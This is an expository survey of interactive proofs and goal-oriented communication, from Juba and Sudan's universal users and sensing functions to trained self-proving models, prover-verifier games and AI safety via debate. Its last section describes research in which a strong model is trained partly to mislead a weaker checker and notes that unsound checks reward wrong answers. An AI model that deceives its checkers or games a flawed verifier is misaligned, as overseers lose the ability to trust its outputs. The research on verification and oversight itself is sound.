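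Juba and Sudan build V from this proof as they did from Shamir's, and it is sound for the same reason. To show that V is well designed, they have to explain how an interpreter with too little memory to store the conversation so far can produce the prover's messages. Condon explains in *The Complexity of Space Bounded Interactive Proof Systems* that when all coins are public, the prover's best reply depends only on the input and the verifier's current configuration, which consists of the contents of its memory and its place in the program and the data. With logarithmic memory, there are only polynomially many configurations.

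Let p(i) be the highest probability of acceptance that any prover can achieve from configuration i, and suppose the next configuration is either j or k. If a coin toss decides between them, then

p(i) = ½(p(j) + p(k)).

If the prover's reply decides, then

p(i) = max{p(j), p(k)}.

Linear programming solves these equations in polynomial time, and the best reply is the one that leads to the larger value, so finding that reply is a problem in P. A problem in P is called P-complete if every other problem in P can be translated into it with logarithmic memory. If Π is P-complete, the interpreter can turn "What is the best next bit?" into an instance of Π and ask the partner. Any server that can help some device of this kind solve Π can therefore also help it prove the answer.

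### Harder problems for a user with little memory

The handheld device can check the answers of a partner that solves PSPACE-complete problems, but it has to keep its coin tosses secret. With secret coins, a user with logarithmic memory can check everything in PSPACE in polynomial time, but Condon shows that with public coins it can check nothing outside P.

She illustrates the value of secrecy with Cynthia Dwork and Larry Stockmeyer's proof that a word is a palindrome. The partner repeatedly sends the word letter by letter. Each time, the user secretly tosses a coin and compares the letters with its own copy of the word, reading it forwards on heads and backwards on tails. The two readings agree for a palindrome such as "abba", but they differ for "abab", so no sequence of letters can match both and the user finds a mismatch at least half the time. Twenty repetitions bring the chance of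 missing the error below one in a million. If the partner could see the coin, it would send the word in whichever direction the user was about to read.

A similar idea lets a user with little memory check a long computation. The partner sends a record of every step, and the user secretly picks one symbol in each step to check. A single pass may well miss an error, but repeating the check many times will probably catch it.

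Juba and Sudan use a proof of this kind to build a V that is sound against all partners for any problem in PSPACE. V requires the interpreter to consist of a fixed verifier with its own secret coins and a separate part that supplies the prover's messages. They could not show that V is well designed. A partner that decides Π might not help the interpreter satisfy V, because they saw no way for the interpreter to produce the prover's messages without polynomial memory. The equations for p(i) don't solve this, since a prover without access to the coins cannot determine which configuration the verifier is in.

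They reduced the difficulty to a question about proofs. A universal strategy for Π with logarithmic memory exists exactly when both the yes and the no answers to Π have logarithmic-memory competitive proofs. In such a proof, the verifier and the honest prover run in polynomial time with logarithmic memory, and the prover can also ask for the answer to any instance of Π. If these proofs exist, the interpreter can play the honest prover, using its partner to answer the questions about Π. Conversely, if a universal strategy exists, it can serve as the verifier, and the prover only has to answer questions about Π. For a PSPACE-complete problem, a proof for the yes answers would be enough, because the no answers can be translated into yes answers.

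The PSPACE-complete case appears to be unsettled as of December 2026. Research on the resources a prover needs has continued, but it measures them differently. *A Resolution-Based Interactive Proof System for UNSAT* (2024) gives a way to prove a formula unsatisfiable in which the prover does only limited work beyond that of a standard solving method. *Towards a Doubly Efficient IP=PSPACE* (2026) describes progress on proofs in which the prover's time is polynomial in the time the original computation takes. Such proofs now exist for computations that use polynomial memory and take slightly more than polynomial time, but a problem in PSPACE may take exponential time. A prover that is fast in this sense can also use far more memory than the handheld device has.

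### Printing and searching

Verification is much simpler when the user can see whether the goal was achieved. In one of Juba and Sudan's physical goals, the user wants its partner to print f(x), where f is a function the user can compute in polynomial time. For plain printing, f(x) is the document x. G = 1 if the partner outputs f(x). V computes f(x) and accepts if one of the partner's messages is exactly that string.

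V and G accept the same runs, so V is sound against every partner, and any partner that can help with the goal can help satisfy V. They accept the same runs because this version of the goal treats the printed text as a message to the user. That suits a printer with a camera over the tray, but not one whose output the user never sees. The goal also covers only this one text, so a single correct printout is enough to verify success, which is not true of the strong printing goal.

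Searching works in much the same way, except that the user can also examine the world for itself. Suppose someone has lost a photograph among a billion files on a public server but has kept its checksum, a short number computed from the file. The user can send the server a location, and the server returns the file stored there. The partner may know where to look. G = 1 if the user has requested some location whose file matches the checksum, and V tests the same condition. A wrong suggestion from the partner wastes one of the user's requests but can't make V accept.

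This V relies on the server to return what is really stored at each location. But the partner can be arbitrarily unreliable, and may even change what the server holds. If a user wants a picture that meets certain specifications and none exists, the partner can make one and upload it. Juba and Sudan use this example to show that the partner's help may be essential when the user couldn't have put such an object there itself.

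They also relate the goal to a theory of awareness by Nikhil Devanur and Lance Fortnow, who measure how unaware someone is of an object by how long they take to come up with it. In these terms, V accepts if the partner's help has made the user aware of a suitable location within the time available. V cannot certify that no suitable object exists, but a user who wants to know that has a different goal.

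### Learning a deep theorem

A partner that knows only a few theorems is little use for solving a hard problem on every input, but it may still have something to teach if it can choose the subject. Juba and Sudan therefore consider a user that wants any theorem, along with a proof that the user could not have found alone.

Checking the proof is routine, but it is harder to check that the proof was difficult to find. For this they use computational depth, a measure that Luis Antunes, Lance Fortnow and colleagues introduced. The depth of a string for a time limit t is the length of the shortest program that prints the string within t steps, minus the length of the shortest program that prints it with no time limit.

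A string of 10,000 zeros is shallow, because a very short program prints it quickly. A string of 10,000 coin tosses is shallow too, because even a program with unlimited time has to contain nearly all of it. But suppose a theorem has a 10,000-bit proof. Given the theorem, a program of perhaps 100 bits can find the first valid proof by trying every string in order, though this would take far too long to be practical. If the shortest program that prints this proof within the time limit has 5,000 bits, the proof has a depth of about 4,900 bits.

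The goal has a difficulty setting k, and the user must state a theorem and then produce a proof of it within t steps. Every proof of the theorem must have a depth of at least some threshold that grows in proportion to log k + log t. The user could otherwise cheat by carrying a proof inside its program, so Juba and Sudan require the proofs to be deep even for someone who is given that program, and also for someone who is given both the program and the contents of the user's memory when it stated the theorem.

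V cannot compute depth directly, but Antunes and colleagues showed that a probabilistic search can find a proof of any theorem that has a shallow one. V runs this search twice, once with the interpreter's program as a hint and once with both its program and its memory. V accepts if both searches fail and the interpreter has produced a valid proof in time. If a shallow proof existed, the search would probably have found it, so V is sound whatever the partner does. V is only approximately well designed, because the search may also find proofs of some theorems just above the depth threshold. Juba and Sudan deal with this by slightly restricting the class of partners, or by letting the required depth vary by a constant factor.

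They also need to show that a user could not reach the goal with a silent partner, which they do using an unproved assumption about pseudorandom generators. A pseudorandom generator stretches a short random string, called a seed, into a long one that no polynomial-time program can tell from real coin tosses. They assume that some generators need seeds of only logarithmic length. Suppose a user working alone produced a theorem and a proof by tossing a million coins. It should do about as well with a million bits from a generator with, say, a 40-bit seed. But then "run the user's program with this seed" is a short and fast description of the proof, so the proof is shallow. If the assumption is false, V still accepts only deep theorems, but the user might be able to find them without a partner.

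Depth measures only how hard a proof is to find, regardless of how beautiful the theorem is. Even a tedious fact about one enormous board position can be deep.

### Testing the partner

Testing concerns the partner itself, unlike the earlier goals, which concern an answer, a page, an object or a proof. Juba and Sudan formulate the Turing test as a goal for the examiner, who talks to two partners, one human and one a computer. G = 1 if the examiner's last output correctly identifies which is which. They offer no verification predicate and say it is unclear how one could exist. If a computer can produce the same replies as a person, with the same probabilities, the examiner's history is equally likely whichever partner is the computer.

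Even a test of computing power runs into this problem. Suppose a user wants to know whether its partner works within t(n) steps on inputs of length n. One calculator multiplies ten-digit numbers column by column, and another adds the first number to itself billions of times. Both give the same answers, and because the model counts rounds of messages rather than seconds, they also produce the same histories. No sound test can therefore certify either that the partner is fast or that it is slow. Timing the replies wouldn't help, since the fast calculator could wait before replying and the slow one could have better hardware.

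Juba and Sudan therefore replace the question with one the user can answer. The partner is promised to belong to one of two classes:

- A weak partner works within t(n) steps.
- An openly able partner can help with every problem that a certain standard type of computer can solve in t(n) + t′(n) steps, and the interpreter that it helps needs only t′(n) steps of its own.

They also limit the length of the partner's program if it is weak, and the length of the interpreter if the partner is able. Without the first limit, a weak partner could look up its answers in a stored table. Ned Block raised a similar objection to the Turing test, and Stuart Shieber proposed a similar limit in reply. The user has to output "weak" or "able".

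The test uses questions that no weak partner can answer correctly throughout. The user lists all computer programs up to a certain length, of which there are only polynomially many, and lets each run for at most t(n) + t′(n) steps. The right answer to question number j is the opposite of the answer that program number j gives to it. With three programs, the list might look like this:

| | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 |
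|---|---|---|---|
| Program 1 | yes | no | no |
| Program 2 | no | no | yes |
| Program 3 | yes | yes | yes |
| Right answer | no | yes | no |

No program in the list gets every question right, because program 1 is wrong on question 1, program 2 on question 2, and program 3 on question 3. A weak partner and the interpreter that talks to it are together equivalent to one of these programs, so they must also get at least one question wrong.

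V accepts the verdict "able" if a short interpreter has used the partner to answer every question correctly. It accepts "weak" if the user has tried every interpreter of the permitted length and all have failed. V is sound for partners that keep the promise. It is also well designed, since at least one of these interpreters will pass with an openly able partner and all of them will fail with a weak one.

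The verdict that a partner is weak depends more on the promise than the verdict that it is powerful. A partner that passes must have either a program longer than the limit or more than t(n) steps of computation, whatever class it comes from. But a powerful partner that stays silent, or replies as a weak one would, will fail with every interpreter, and the user will call it weak. The promise excludes such partners, but the user cannot tell from the history whether the promise is true.

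The user must also be able to compute the right answers itself, which takes more computation than a weak partner can do. Juba and Sudan compare this to a teacher testing whether a student can solve problems the teacher can already solve.

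## Judging progress over an endless run: sensing functions, 2011–2012

In all the tests of 2009, the user eventually accepts and stops, and it must be right with near certainty when it does. An office computer that prints documents year after year has no such stopping point. If it sends a file in the wrong format, detects that the page came out blank and changes the format, the mistake wastes one page but does no lasting harm. In *Theory of goal-oriented communication in infinite executions*, Juba (2011) notes that the earlier model covered goals in which the user tries to reach a certain state, but not goals in which it tries to keep up effective communication over time.

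Goldreich and colleagues rebuilt the theory to include such goals. Because a user might never be certain about its partner, the new model lets it act on an assumption, benefit while the assumption holds, and drop it if it turns out to be false.

The new model also drops the 2008 paper's requirement that the partner be very powerful, which critics had objected to. The partner may even have less computing power than the user. For example, a printer is useful because it can put ink on paper, which the computer could not do with any amount of computing power.

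### The referee and compact goals

A goal now has two parts: a description of how the world may behave, and a referee. The referee is a function R that takes the whole endless sequence of the world's states and outputs 1 for success or 0 for failure. It is only a mathematical definition of success, and the user gets no information about its verdict unless the world sends some.

The world can toss coins and make choices that have no probabilities, such as which documents arrive for printing. The user achieves the goal with a given partner if the run succeeds with probability 1 whatever those choices are. Goldreich and colleagues usually require this from every starting state, as in the 2009 definition of a helpful partner, but the starting state now includes the state of the world.

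"With probability 1" makes sense only if the set of successful runs has a probability, and for some referees it doesn't. Goldreich and colleagues therefore concentrate on compact goals, in which the verdict on the run depends on verdicts on single moments. A function R′ takes the world's current state, which may include a record of earlier ones, and outputs 1 if all is well, 0 for a failure, or ⊥ if it is too early to tell. The run succeeds if it meets two conditions:

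- R′ outputs 0 only finitely many times.
- R′ never gets stuck on ⊥ forever.

Many compact goals consist of an endless series of jobs, or sessions, where R′ outputs ⊥ during a job and 1 or 0 at the end. A printer's run is a success if it spoils the first 10,000 pages and none after that, but a failure if it spoils pages 10, 100, 1,000 and so on, even though the proportion of spoiled pages shrinks towards zero.

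No finite part of such a run determines whether it succeeds. Even after a million pages, the printer may start spoiling every page or stop spoiling them altogether. The user therefore cannot wait for proof of success before acting.

### Sensing functions

The user instead relies on a sensing function, which it computes from its own state in every round. The function outputs 1 if there is no sign of trouble and 0 if there is. Each sensing function belongs to a particular user strategy, since a sign of trouble for a program that sends PostScript may not be one for a program that sends plain text.

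Take a user strategy B and a partner A. Whatever state the run starts in, the sensing function is

- safe with B and A if, with probability 1, the run either succeeds or contains infinitely many alarms;
- viable with B and A if, with probability 1, the run contains only finitely many alarms.

If a sensing function has both properties, B achieves the goal with A. Viability ensures that the alarms eventually stop, and safety means they would never stop in a failed run.

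Safety replaces soundness and requires much less at any one moment. Suppose someone inspects one page in five, picked at random once the page is in the tray, and reports any spoiled page to the computer. Most spoiled pages go unnoticed, so the computer learns very little about the page it has just printed when it gets no report, and a sound test could not accept on that basis. But if the printer spoils infinitely many pages, the inspector will almost certainly catch infinitely many of them, so the signal is safe. It is also viable with any strategy and printer that together spoil only finitely many pages.

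The 2009 theory also required a test that helpful partners can help the user pass. Goldreich and colleagues replace this requirement with a stronger kind of helpfulness, which they call guarded. A partner is helpful in this sense if some user strategy has a sensing function that is viable with that partner and safe with every partner in the class. A class in which every partner meets this condition corresponds to a well-designed verifiable goal.

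### What a time limit adds

Ordinary safety puts no limit on how long the user must wait for an alarm. The strong versions of both properties add a time limit T, which may depend on the size of the job:

- Strong safety: after a failure, with probability at least 2/3, either an alarm follows within T rounds or the run as a whole still succeeds. If R′ has output only ⊥ for T rounds, the same holds for the next T rounds.
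- Strong viability: with probability at least 2/3, there are no alarms after the first T rounds.

Because of the exception for runs that still succeed, the sensing function need not report an old failure from which the user has recovered. Goldreich and colleagues also define a "very strong" safety without this exception, but they point out that it makes sensing functions needlessly harder to design.

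The office inspections show how the two kinds of safety differ. If the printer spoils every page, the chance that an inspection catches one of the first five is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67.2%, just over the required 2/3. If it spoils only pages 10, 100, 1,000 and so on, each spoiled page still has a one-in-five chance of causing an alarm, but the gap between spoiled pages eventually exceeds any fixed time limit. The inspections are therefore safe with this printer but not strongly safe.

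### Two printers and one bit of feedback

Goldreich and colleagues use two simple printers to show that a user may need feedback even in an endless run. In each round, the world gives the user a bit that must appear in print two rounds later. The plain printer prints the bit it receives, and the inverting printer prints the opposite. Both printers are helpful, because one user can succeed by forwarding every bit to the plain printer, and another by flipping every bit before sending it to the inverting printer. In a more realistic version, one printer takes PostScript and the other takes PDF.

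If the user receives only new bits to print, no strategy works with both printers. For any fixed choice of the world's bits and the user's coin tosses, the user has the same history with either printer, so it sends the same bits. In every round, it sends either the right bit or the opposite one, so exactly one of the two printers would print the wrong bit. Over an endless run, at least one printer would therefore print infinitely many wrong bits. Any strategy thus fails with probability at least 1/2 with one of them.

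One extra bit per round fixes this if the world uses it to report whether the last printed bit was correct. The user begins by forwarding the bits unchanged. If the world reports an error, the user flips every bit from then on and loses only the few bits already on their way.

### Try, sense, switch

The same method works for much larger classes of partners. Suppose the user can list its possible strategies as B₁, B₂, B₃ and so on, each with a sensing function and a time limit Tᵢ. Goldreich and colleagues proved that a universal strategy exists for a class of partners 𝒜 if every sensing function in the list is safe with all partners in 𝒜 and, for each partner in 𝒜, at least one of them is strongly viable.

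The universal strategy starts with B₁. It ignores alarms for the first T₁ rounds, because even a good strategy may need time to recover from whatever happened earlier. After that, it switches to B₂ at the first alarm, ignores alarms for T₂ rounds, and continues in this way.

Assume for now that strong viability holds with certainty instead of probability 2/3. If the user reaches a strategy whose sensing function is viable with its partner, there are no alarms after the grace period, so the user keeps that strategy for good. The user must therefore settle on this strategy or an earlier one, though it never finds out that its search is over. The strategy it settles on causes only finitely many alarms, and by safety a failed run would have caused infinitely many, so the run succeeds. The user made only finitely many errors before it settled, and these don't affect success on a compact goal.

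When strong viability holds only with probability 2/3, the user may abandon a good strategy through bad luck. The user therefore goes through the list in the order 1, 1, 2, 1, 2, 3, 1, 2, 3, 4 and so on, returning to every strategy infinitely often. The chance of abandoning a good strategy on each of ten visits is at most 1/3¹⁰, or about one in 59,000, and the chance of abandoning it on every visit is zero.

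Ordinary safety is enough for this theorem, but it doesn't limit the number of errors in advance, as strong safety does. If the guarantees hold with certainty, each wrong strategy causes at most 4Tᵢ errors on average, and the right one at most 2Tᵢ. With a time limit of Tᵢ = 10 rounds for every strategy, a user that succeeds with the fifth makes at most 4 × 40 + 20 = 180 errors on average.

Prompt feedback can therefore spare the user many errors. Suppose the world reports every error truthfully but a million rounds late. A user that relies on these reports will eventually succeed, but it may make a million errors before it first changes its strategy. It would do much better with a sensing function that detects trouble within ten rounds.

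The number of errors also depends on how far down the list the right strategy is. As in the 2009 theory, a secret prefix can make a long search unavoidable. Goldreich and colleagues therefore recommend ordering the list to reflect what the user expects.

The theorem can also apply to both parties at once. Suppose the computer's goal is to get its pages printed, and the printer's owner wants payment. If each side uses a strategy that is universal for its own goal and helpful to the other side, both succeed, even if neither knew the other's strategy in advance.

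### Where the signal comes from

In the two-printer example, the signal comes from the world. If the world sends the user every verdict of R′, those verdicts are a sensing function that is safe with every partner and viable whenever the user's strategy works. A universal strategy then exists for any class of partners that are helpful to strategies in the list. The same is true if the user can see the whole state of the world and compute R′.

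The signal can also come from the partner, even if the user doesn't trust it. Suppose the world sends an endless series of yes-or-no questions about some problem and never reveals whether the answers were right. The user can check its partner's answers with interactive proofs and treat a failed check as an alarm. A program checker may also work, but it assumes that the partner has no memory.

Some partners have memory but also a reset command. If the same known message returns every partner in the class to its initial state, the user can send that message before each question. The user can then treat the partner as a memoryless program and, if complexity theorists are right, check some answers that can't be checked with interactive proofs.

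Resets can also cause problems because some partners give wrong answers for a while before they start to work properly, and each reset brings the wrong answers back. Goldreich and colleagues have the user ask the same question many times after each reset and take the majority answer. For the i-th question, the user repeats this over a number of resets proportional to log i, which keeps the chance of a wrong result to at most 1/(i + 1)². These bounds add up to about 0.64 over the endless series, so on average the user gets less than one wrong answer in total.

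Practice runs can reduce the number of errors further. Suppose a driver garbles every document that contains a certain symbol, and the real documents are thousands of pages long. A one-line test document would reveal the fault with much less work. Goldreich and colleagues consider a user that can start practice sessions itself and resets its partner before every session. The user practices on all possible jobs in order of increasing size and switches strategy when practice causes too many alarms. The total number of errors then has a limit that does not grow with the size of the real jobs, and practice takes up no more than a fixed share of the rounds. The error limit can still be very large, because it depends on how many jobs there are up to the size at which the wrong strategies' faults appear.

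### Signals that no partner can fake

Goldreich and colleagues also proved a counterpart of the 2009 theorem on tests that are sound for helpful partners. It concerns a user strategy B that can achieve the goal with some partner. A padded version of B behaves like B but adds a prefix to its messages. If B's sensing function is strongly safe with every partner that is helpful to some padded version of B, then it is strongly safe with every partner, including hostile ones, although the permitted error probability doubles. The proof again uses a two-faced partner.

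The proof depends on the time limit. If a hostile partner defeats a strongly safe signal, the evidence appears within some finite part of the run, so the two-faced partner has to imitate only that part.

Ordinary safety does not extend to all partners in this way. Suppose the world reports every printing error and a universal strategy succeeds with every helpful printer. A sensing function that always outputs 1 is then safe with these printers, because no run with them fails. With an unplugged printer, every page fails and the function still outputs 1.

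### Succeeding without any signal

Some endless goals need no feedback. In an example from Goldreich and colleagues, the world begins each session by giving the user a text x, and the session succeeds if the world receives a related text f(x) from the partner before the session ends. The world ignores anything else it receives. Printing is a goal of this kind if the user wants a correct page in the tray and doesn't mind spoiled sheets alongside it.

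In session i, the user tries the first i strategies in its list in order, using the same text each time, and then ends the session. If strategy 7 works with the partner, the user can fail only in the first six sessions.

Some partners also need a few sessions before they work properly with a given user. To allow for this, the user runs each strategy i times in session i. If the partner needs 20 sessions, the user can fail in the first 20 but not after that. The method is inefficient, since session 100 takes 10,000 attempts to produce one page. The user never learns which attempt worked and doesn't need to.

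This method would not help with the plain and inverting printers, because there the world requires the right bit in every round and the user has only one attempt per round.

### Why a user that stops needs a check

The same method also fails if the user has only one page to print. The user would have to stop after some number of strategies, say 1,000, and the printer might need number 1,001. In an endless series of sessions, such failures do not matter because the user gets further down its list each time.

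One-shot goals are goals that end after one session, and they include all the goals of the 2009 theory. For these goals, as in the equivalence theorem, a universal strategy's decision to stop is a safe and viable sensing function. But in an endless run, the sensing function we can extract from a universal strategy may be the trivial one that always outputs 1.

A one-shot check must also work without delay. A computer that will print more pages tomorrow can still use an alarm that arrives ten rounds late, but a user that has already ended its only session cannot. The one-shot user must therefore be able to predict the verdict before it sends its last message.

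A reliable one-shot strategy may not achieve the corresponding endless goal. In an endless series of jobs, a strategy that fails at each job with probability one in a million, independently of the others, will almost certainly fail infinitely often. The user can avoid this by becoming more careful with each job. If it reduces the chance of failure at job i to one in a million divided by i², for example by repeating its checks, the expected number of failures over the whole series is less than two millionths.

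### What a monitor can settle about a single run

Engineers who monitor running software also want to know what a program can decide by observing an endless run. Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*, treat a property as a set of endless runs and define two basic types:

- A safety property requires that some bad thing never happens. If a run violates it, some finite beginning of the run is already beyond repair, whatever follows.
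- A liveness property requires that some good thing eventually happens. Every finite beginning, however bad, has a continuation that satisfies the property.

"The printer never prints a page twice" is a safety property, and "the printer eventually prints the report" is a liveness property. Safety in this sense is different from the safety of a sensing function.

Alpern and Schneider proved that every property combines a safety property with a liveness property. For a property P, the safety part requires that no finite beginning of the run rules P out. The liveness part allows every run that satisfies P, and every run with a finite beginning that rules P out. A run that satisfies both parts must therefore satisfy P. For example, "the printer prints the report, and nothing before it" combines "the printer prints nothing else before the report" with "the printer eventually prints the report".

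If R′ never outputs ⊥, success in a compact goal means only finitely many failures. This is a liveness property, because endless success can follow any finite series of failures. A monitor that received every verdict of R′ could therefore never establish that the run had failed. It could never establish that the run had succeeded either, because the failures might start again.

Under Pnueli and Zaks's general definition, a property is monitorable if, whatever has happened so far, some continuation would allow the monitor to give a final verdict of yes or no. Diekert, Muscholl and Walukiewicz, in *A Note on Monitors and Büchi automata*, give "infinitely many a's" as an example of a non-monitorable property. If each a stands for a failure, the opposite property is "only finitely many failures". It is not monitorable either, because negating a property only swaps the yes and no verdicts.

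Even for a monitorable property, the monitor may never reach a verdict. *An Operational Guide to Monitorability* considers the requirement that failure never occurs and success eventually does. This is monitorable under Pnueli and Zaks's definition because a failure could always still happen, which would show that the run violates the requirement. But the monitor can never confirm that a run meets the requirement, or reject a run in which neither success nor failure occurs. Other researchers use stricter definitions that exclude this requirement. According to the extended version, *An Operational Guide to Monitorability with Applications to Regular Properties*, several of these cover only certain safety properties.

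A sensing function can help with goals that no monitor can decide, because the user only needs to know when to try something else, not a final verdict, and it can tolerate some late or false alarms. But the monitor in this comparison sees every failure, while the user of the two printers sees none until the world starts sending reports.

*Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009) uses that name for requirements on the whole set of runs that a system can produce. One of its examples is the average response time over all runs. A run with a ten-second delay may be acceptable if such runs are rare but not if they are common, so it cannot be judged on its own.

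Another example is noninterference, a secrecy policy under which the commands of users with high clearance must not affect what users with low clearance observe. Suppose a junior employee sees that the office printer is busy. We can't tell from this run alone whether that reveals that a director is printing, because it depends on what the employee would have seen in a different run, where the director printed nothing.

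Clarkson and Schneider also describe a system that outputs 0, 1 or the value of a secret bit, and nothing determines which. Its possible outputs are the same whatever the secret is, so it satisfies a policy that the possible outputs must not depend on the secret. A second system always outputs the secret bit, so it violates the policy. Yet every run of the second system is a possible run of the first, so a monitor that accepts every run of the first will also accept every run of the second.

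The referee judges one run at a time, so it cannot express such requirements unless the world's state includes information about how the partner would behave in other runs. The strong printing goal raises the same problem. Juba and Sudan had avoided it by letting the goal depend on the partner's whole rule.

A reset command lets the user compare runs by returning the partner to its initial state, changing one thing and checking whether the replies differ. If the partner uses no randomness and its replies change when only the secret changes, this proves a leak. Unchanged replies rule out a leak only for the messages the user has tried.

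## Trained partners and checkers that make mistakes, 2018–2026

In the theory so far, the partner is given, and the user has to search for a way of talking to it that produces evidence. A developer who trains an AI model can instead fix the check and train the partner until it passes. But training yields a partner that succeeds on most inputs, whereas the 2009 definitions require success on every input. The check can also be wrong if a model or a person carries it out.

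### Training a partner to prove its answers

Suppose a student asks a language model an algebra question and gets the answer 42. The model scores 90% on algebra tests, but that average doesn't tell the student whether 42 is right. Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues (2024), in *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness*, propose training models to follow each answer with an interactive proof. They call such models self-proving. (The 2025 conference version has the title *A Theory for Worst-Case vs. Average-Case Guarantees for LLMs*.)

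The user has a checking program V, which somebody has written by hand for one particular function. V receives an input x and the model's answer, may question the model, and then accepts or rejects. V must be sound against every partner, with an error probability of at most s on every input. The model has to meet a looser standard. It is β-self-proving if

Pr[V accepts the model's answer to x] ≥ β,

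where x is drawn at random from some distribution of inputs.

Soundness thus holds for every input, even though the model's success rate is only an average. If a user asks about an input unlike any in the training data, the model may fail to prove its answer, but V will still accept a wrong answer with probability at most s. If the proof fails, the user can ask again or find a better model. The proof rate β also limits how inaccurate the model can be, since at least a fraction β − s of its answers must be right.

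Amit and colleagues tested this on the greatest common divisor of two numbers. To prove that 53 is the greatest common divisor of 212 and 159, the model sends the coefficients 1 and −1. V checks that 1 × 212 − 1 × 159 = 53 and that 53 divides both numbers. Every common divisor of two numbers also divides any such combination of them, so a combination that divides both must be their greatest common divisor. V therefore never accepts a wrong answer, which means s = 0.

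They used three training methods:

- In transcript learning, the model imitates recorded exchanges that V accepted.
- In reinforcement learning from verifier feedback, the model makes its own attempts, and training makes the accepted ones more likely. This needs no recorded proofs, but the model must already succeed some of the time.
- In annotated transcript learning, the recorded exchanges also include some intermediate steps of Euclid's algorithm, which finds the coefficients.

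The model was a small transformer, the type of network behind chatbots, with 6.3 million parameters. It performed as follows on 1,000 new pairs of numbers up to 10,000.

| Training | Right answers | Answers proved |
|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 99.8% | – |
| Transcripts | 98.8% | 60.3% |
| Transcripts, then verifier feedback | 98.9% | 78.3% |
| Transcripts with intermediate steps | 98.6% | 96.0% |

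All four versions were almost equally accurate, but they differed greatly in how often they could prove their answers correct. A user who insisted on proofs would discard nearly two in five of the right answers from the model trained on plain transcripts. Bellare and Goldwasser had traced such a gap between answering and proving to the partner's computing power, but here it came from training, and better training nearly closed it. The feedback method took over a month on one graphics processor, while a typical run with intermediate steps took 75 minutes. The models also proved answers for pairs that need more steps than the training examples showed, so they were not just repeating the steps they had seen.

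Transcript learning needs accepted proofs to train on. If an honest partner can work in polynomial time, the developer can run one to produce them. Otherwise the developer may be able to start from a proof and construct the problem it solves. For instance, some cryptographic systems need a prime p together with the factors of p − 1. Factoring p − 1 is hard, but a developer can choose the factors first, multiply them, add one, and test whether the result is prime. Amit and colleagues caution that a model trained this way may learn the quirks of the construction instead of a method that works on other problems.

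They also proved that, under simplifying assumptions that real networks don't satisfy, the number of examples transcript learning needs grows with the square of the proof's length. Halving the proof's length would then cut the number of examples to a quarter.

By their account, developers have since applied the feedback method widely to full-scale language models, under the name reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards. The guarantee carries over only if the check is sound. Otherwise, training also rewards the wrong answers that the check accepts. Each V also covers only one function, and somebody has to write that V and prove it sound.

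### When the checker learns too

Nobody knows how to write such a V for many tasks, such as deciding whether a program matches an English description. *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games* (Anil, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) had already tried training the checker along with the partner. In this game, the checker is rewarded for answering a yes-or-no question correctly, and the partner is rewarded whenever the checker answers yes, even if that is wrong. The two therefore cooperate when the correct answer is yes and compete when it is no.

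In one example, the task is to decide whether an image contains a blue plus sign. The partner learns to send the position of the plus, and the checker learns to look there. If the image has no plus, the partner sends the position of whatever looks most like one, and the checker rejects it. Checkers trained only with cooperative partners were easy to deceive.

Anil and colleagues found that the outcome depends on the order in which the players choose their strategies. If the partner goes first, the checker can exploit any information in the partner's messages, so the partner does best by revealing nothing. If the checker sees the question before choosing a strategy, it can simply choose "always yes" or "always no", whichever is right, and never learn to check anything. If both choose at once, before seeing the question, they can get stuck with a checker that ignores the partner and a partner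 that sends nonsense, because neither gains by changing alone. The stable outcomes are exactly the sound and complete checks only when the checker commits first, before seeing the question. This matches the older theory, in which the test is fixed and has to withstand any partner.

Hammond and Adam-Day (2024), in *Neural Interactive Proofs*, showed that this result relies on the partner sending only one message and the check never accepting a false claim. These restrictions limit the method to NP, the claims that have short evidence. They let the two sides exchange several messages and scored both on worst-case rather than average performance. Under these conditions, if the checker commits first, the approximately stable outcomes are exactly the valid interactive proofs, and the method can in principle cover all of PSPACE.

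Finding such an outcome by training is much harder. A finite set of examples may not include the worst case, and standard training methods don't reliably reach this type of equilibrium. Hammond and Adam-Day therefore ran two experiments with simpler training.

In the first, a checker too weak to decide by itself had to determine whether two graphs of about ten points were isomorphic. In the version with several messages, it learned to decide almost perfectly with a partner's help. The checker can use a simple strategy in this version, naming a random point in one graph and asking the partner for the matching point in the other. It can't do this in the one-message game because it can't ask anything.

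In the second experiment, the checker had to tell correct Python programs from copies with a subtle bug, typically a change of about seven characters. OpenAI's GPT-4o was the partner and the smaller GPT-4o-mini was the checker. The best protocols improved accuracy by around 11% over a checker trained alone. A version with two partners that could not communicate had the fewest programs that the checker misjudged in all ten trials.

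These gains are modest, and Hammond and Adam-Day stress that the method does not guarantee safety in its current form. They add that it trains a strong model partly to mislead a weaker one, a skill that might also work on people. They report that Kirchner and colleagues (2024) trained language models on the one-message game and found that the helpful partner became more accurate and the checker harder to fool. The main aim of that work was to make solutions easier for people to read.

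*Verify to Amplify* (2026) uses a constructed example to show a weakness of learning to check by imitation. An expert checker supervises a model that proposes solutions. Whenever a checker wrongly rejects a correct proposal, the model becomes likely to propose one specific bad solution. The expert never makes this mistake, so its records don't contain the bad solution. A learner that imitates the expert will sometimes make the mistake, and will then probably have to judge the bad solution without any example of the expert rejecting it.

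Let d measure how varied the possible checkers are, and let m be the number of training records. In this example, an imitator must either reject a fixed share of correct solutions or accept wrong ones at a rate of about d/m. A learner that gets the right verdicts on exchanges its own mistakes produce accepts wrong solutions at a rate of only about 1/m. With d = 100 and m = 10,000, these two rates are roughly 1% and 0.01%, ignoring constant and logarithmic factors.

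### What an opponent adds

In *AI Safety via Debate* (2018), Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed giving the user a second partner that argues against the first. Suppose the first partner claims to know the sum of 1,024 numbers, and the user has time to look up only one of the numbers. The partner states the sum of each half, and the user checks that the two sums add up to the claimed total. If the total is wrong, at least one of the two sums is wrong. The opponent points out a wrong one, and the partner splits that half the same way. After ten splits one number is left, and the user looks it up.

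A capable opponent exposes any false total this way. A user that chose the halves at random could miss a single wrong number 1,023 times out of 1,024. The sum-check protocol catches such errors with one partner, but it needs polynomials and random numbers. In a debate, the user only has to follow the dispute to its end. If the debaters have unlimited computing power, debate can settle any problem in PSPACE, the same class of problems that a single partner can prove.

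Real debaters have limited computing power, so Jonah Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras (2023) designed debates in which both sides work in polynomial time. Hammond and Adam-Day explain that, under suitable assumptions, such a debate can verify any polynomial-time computation while consulting human judgment only a constant number of times.

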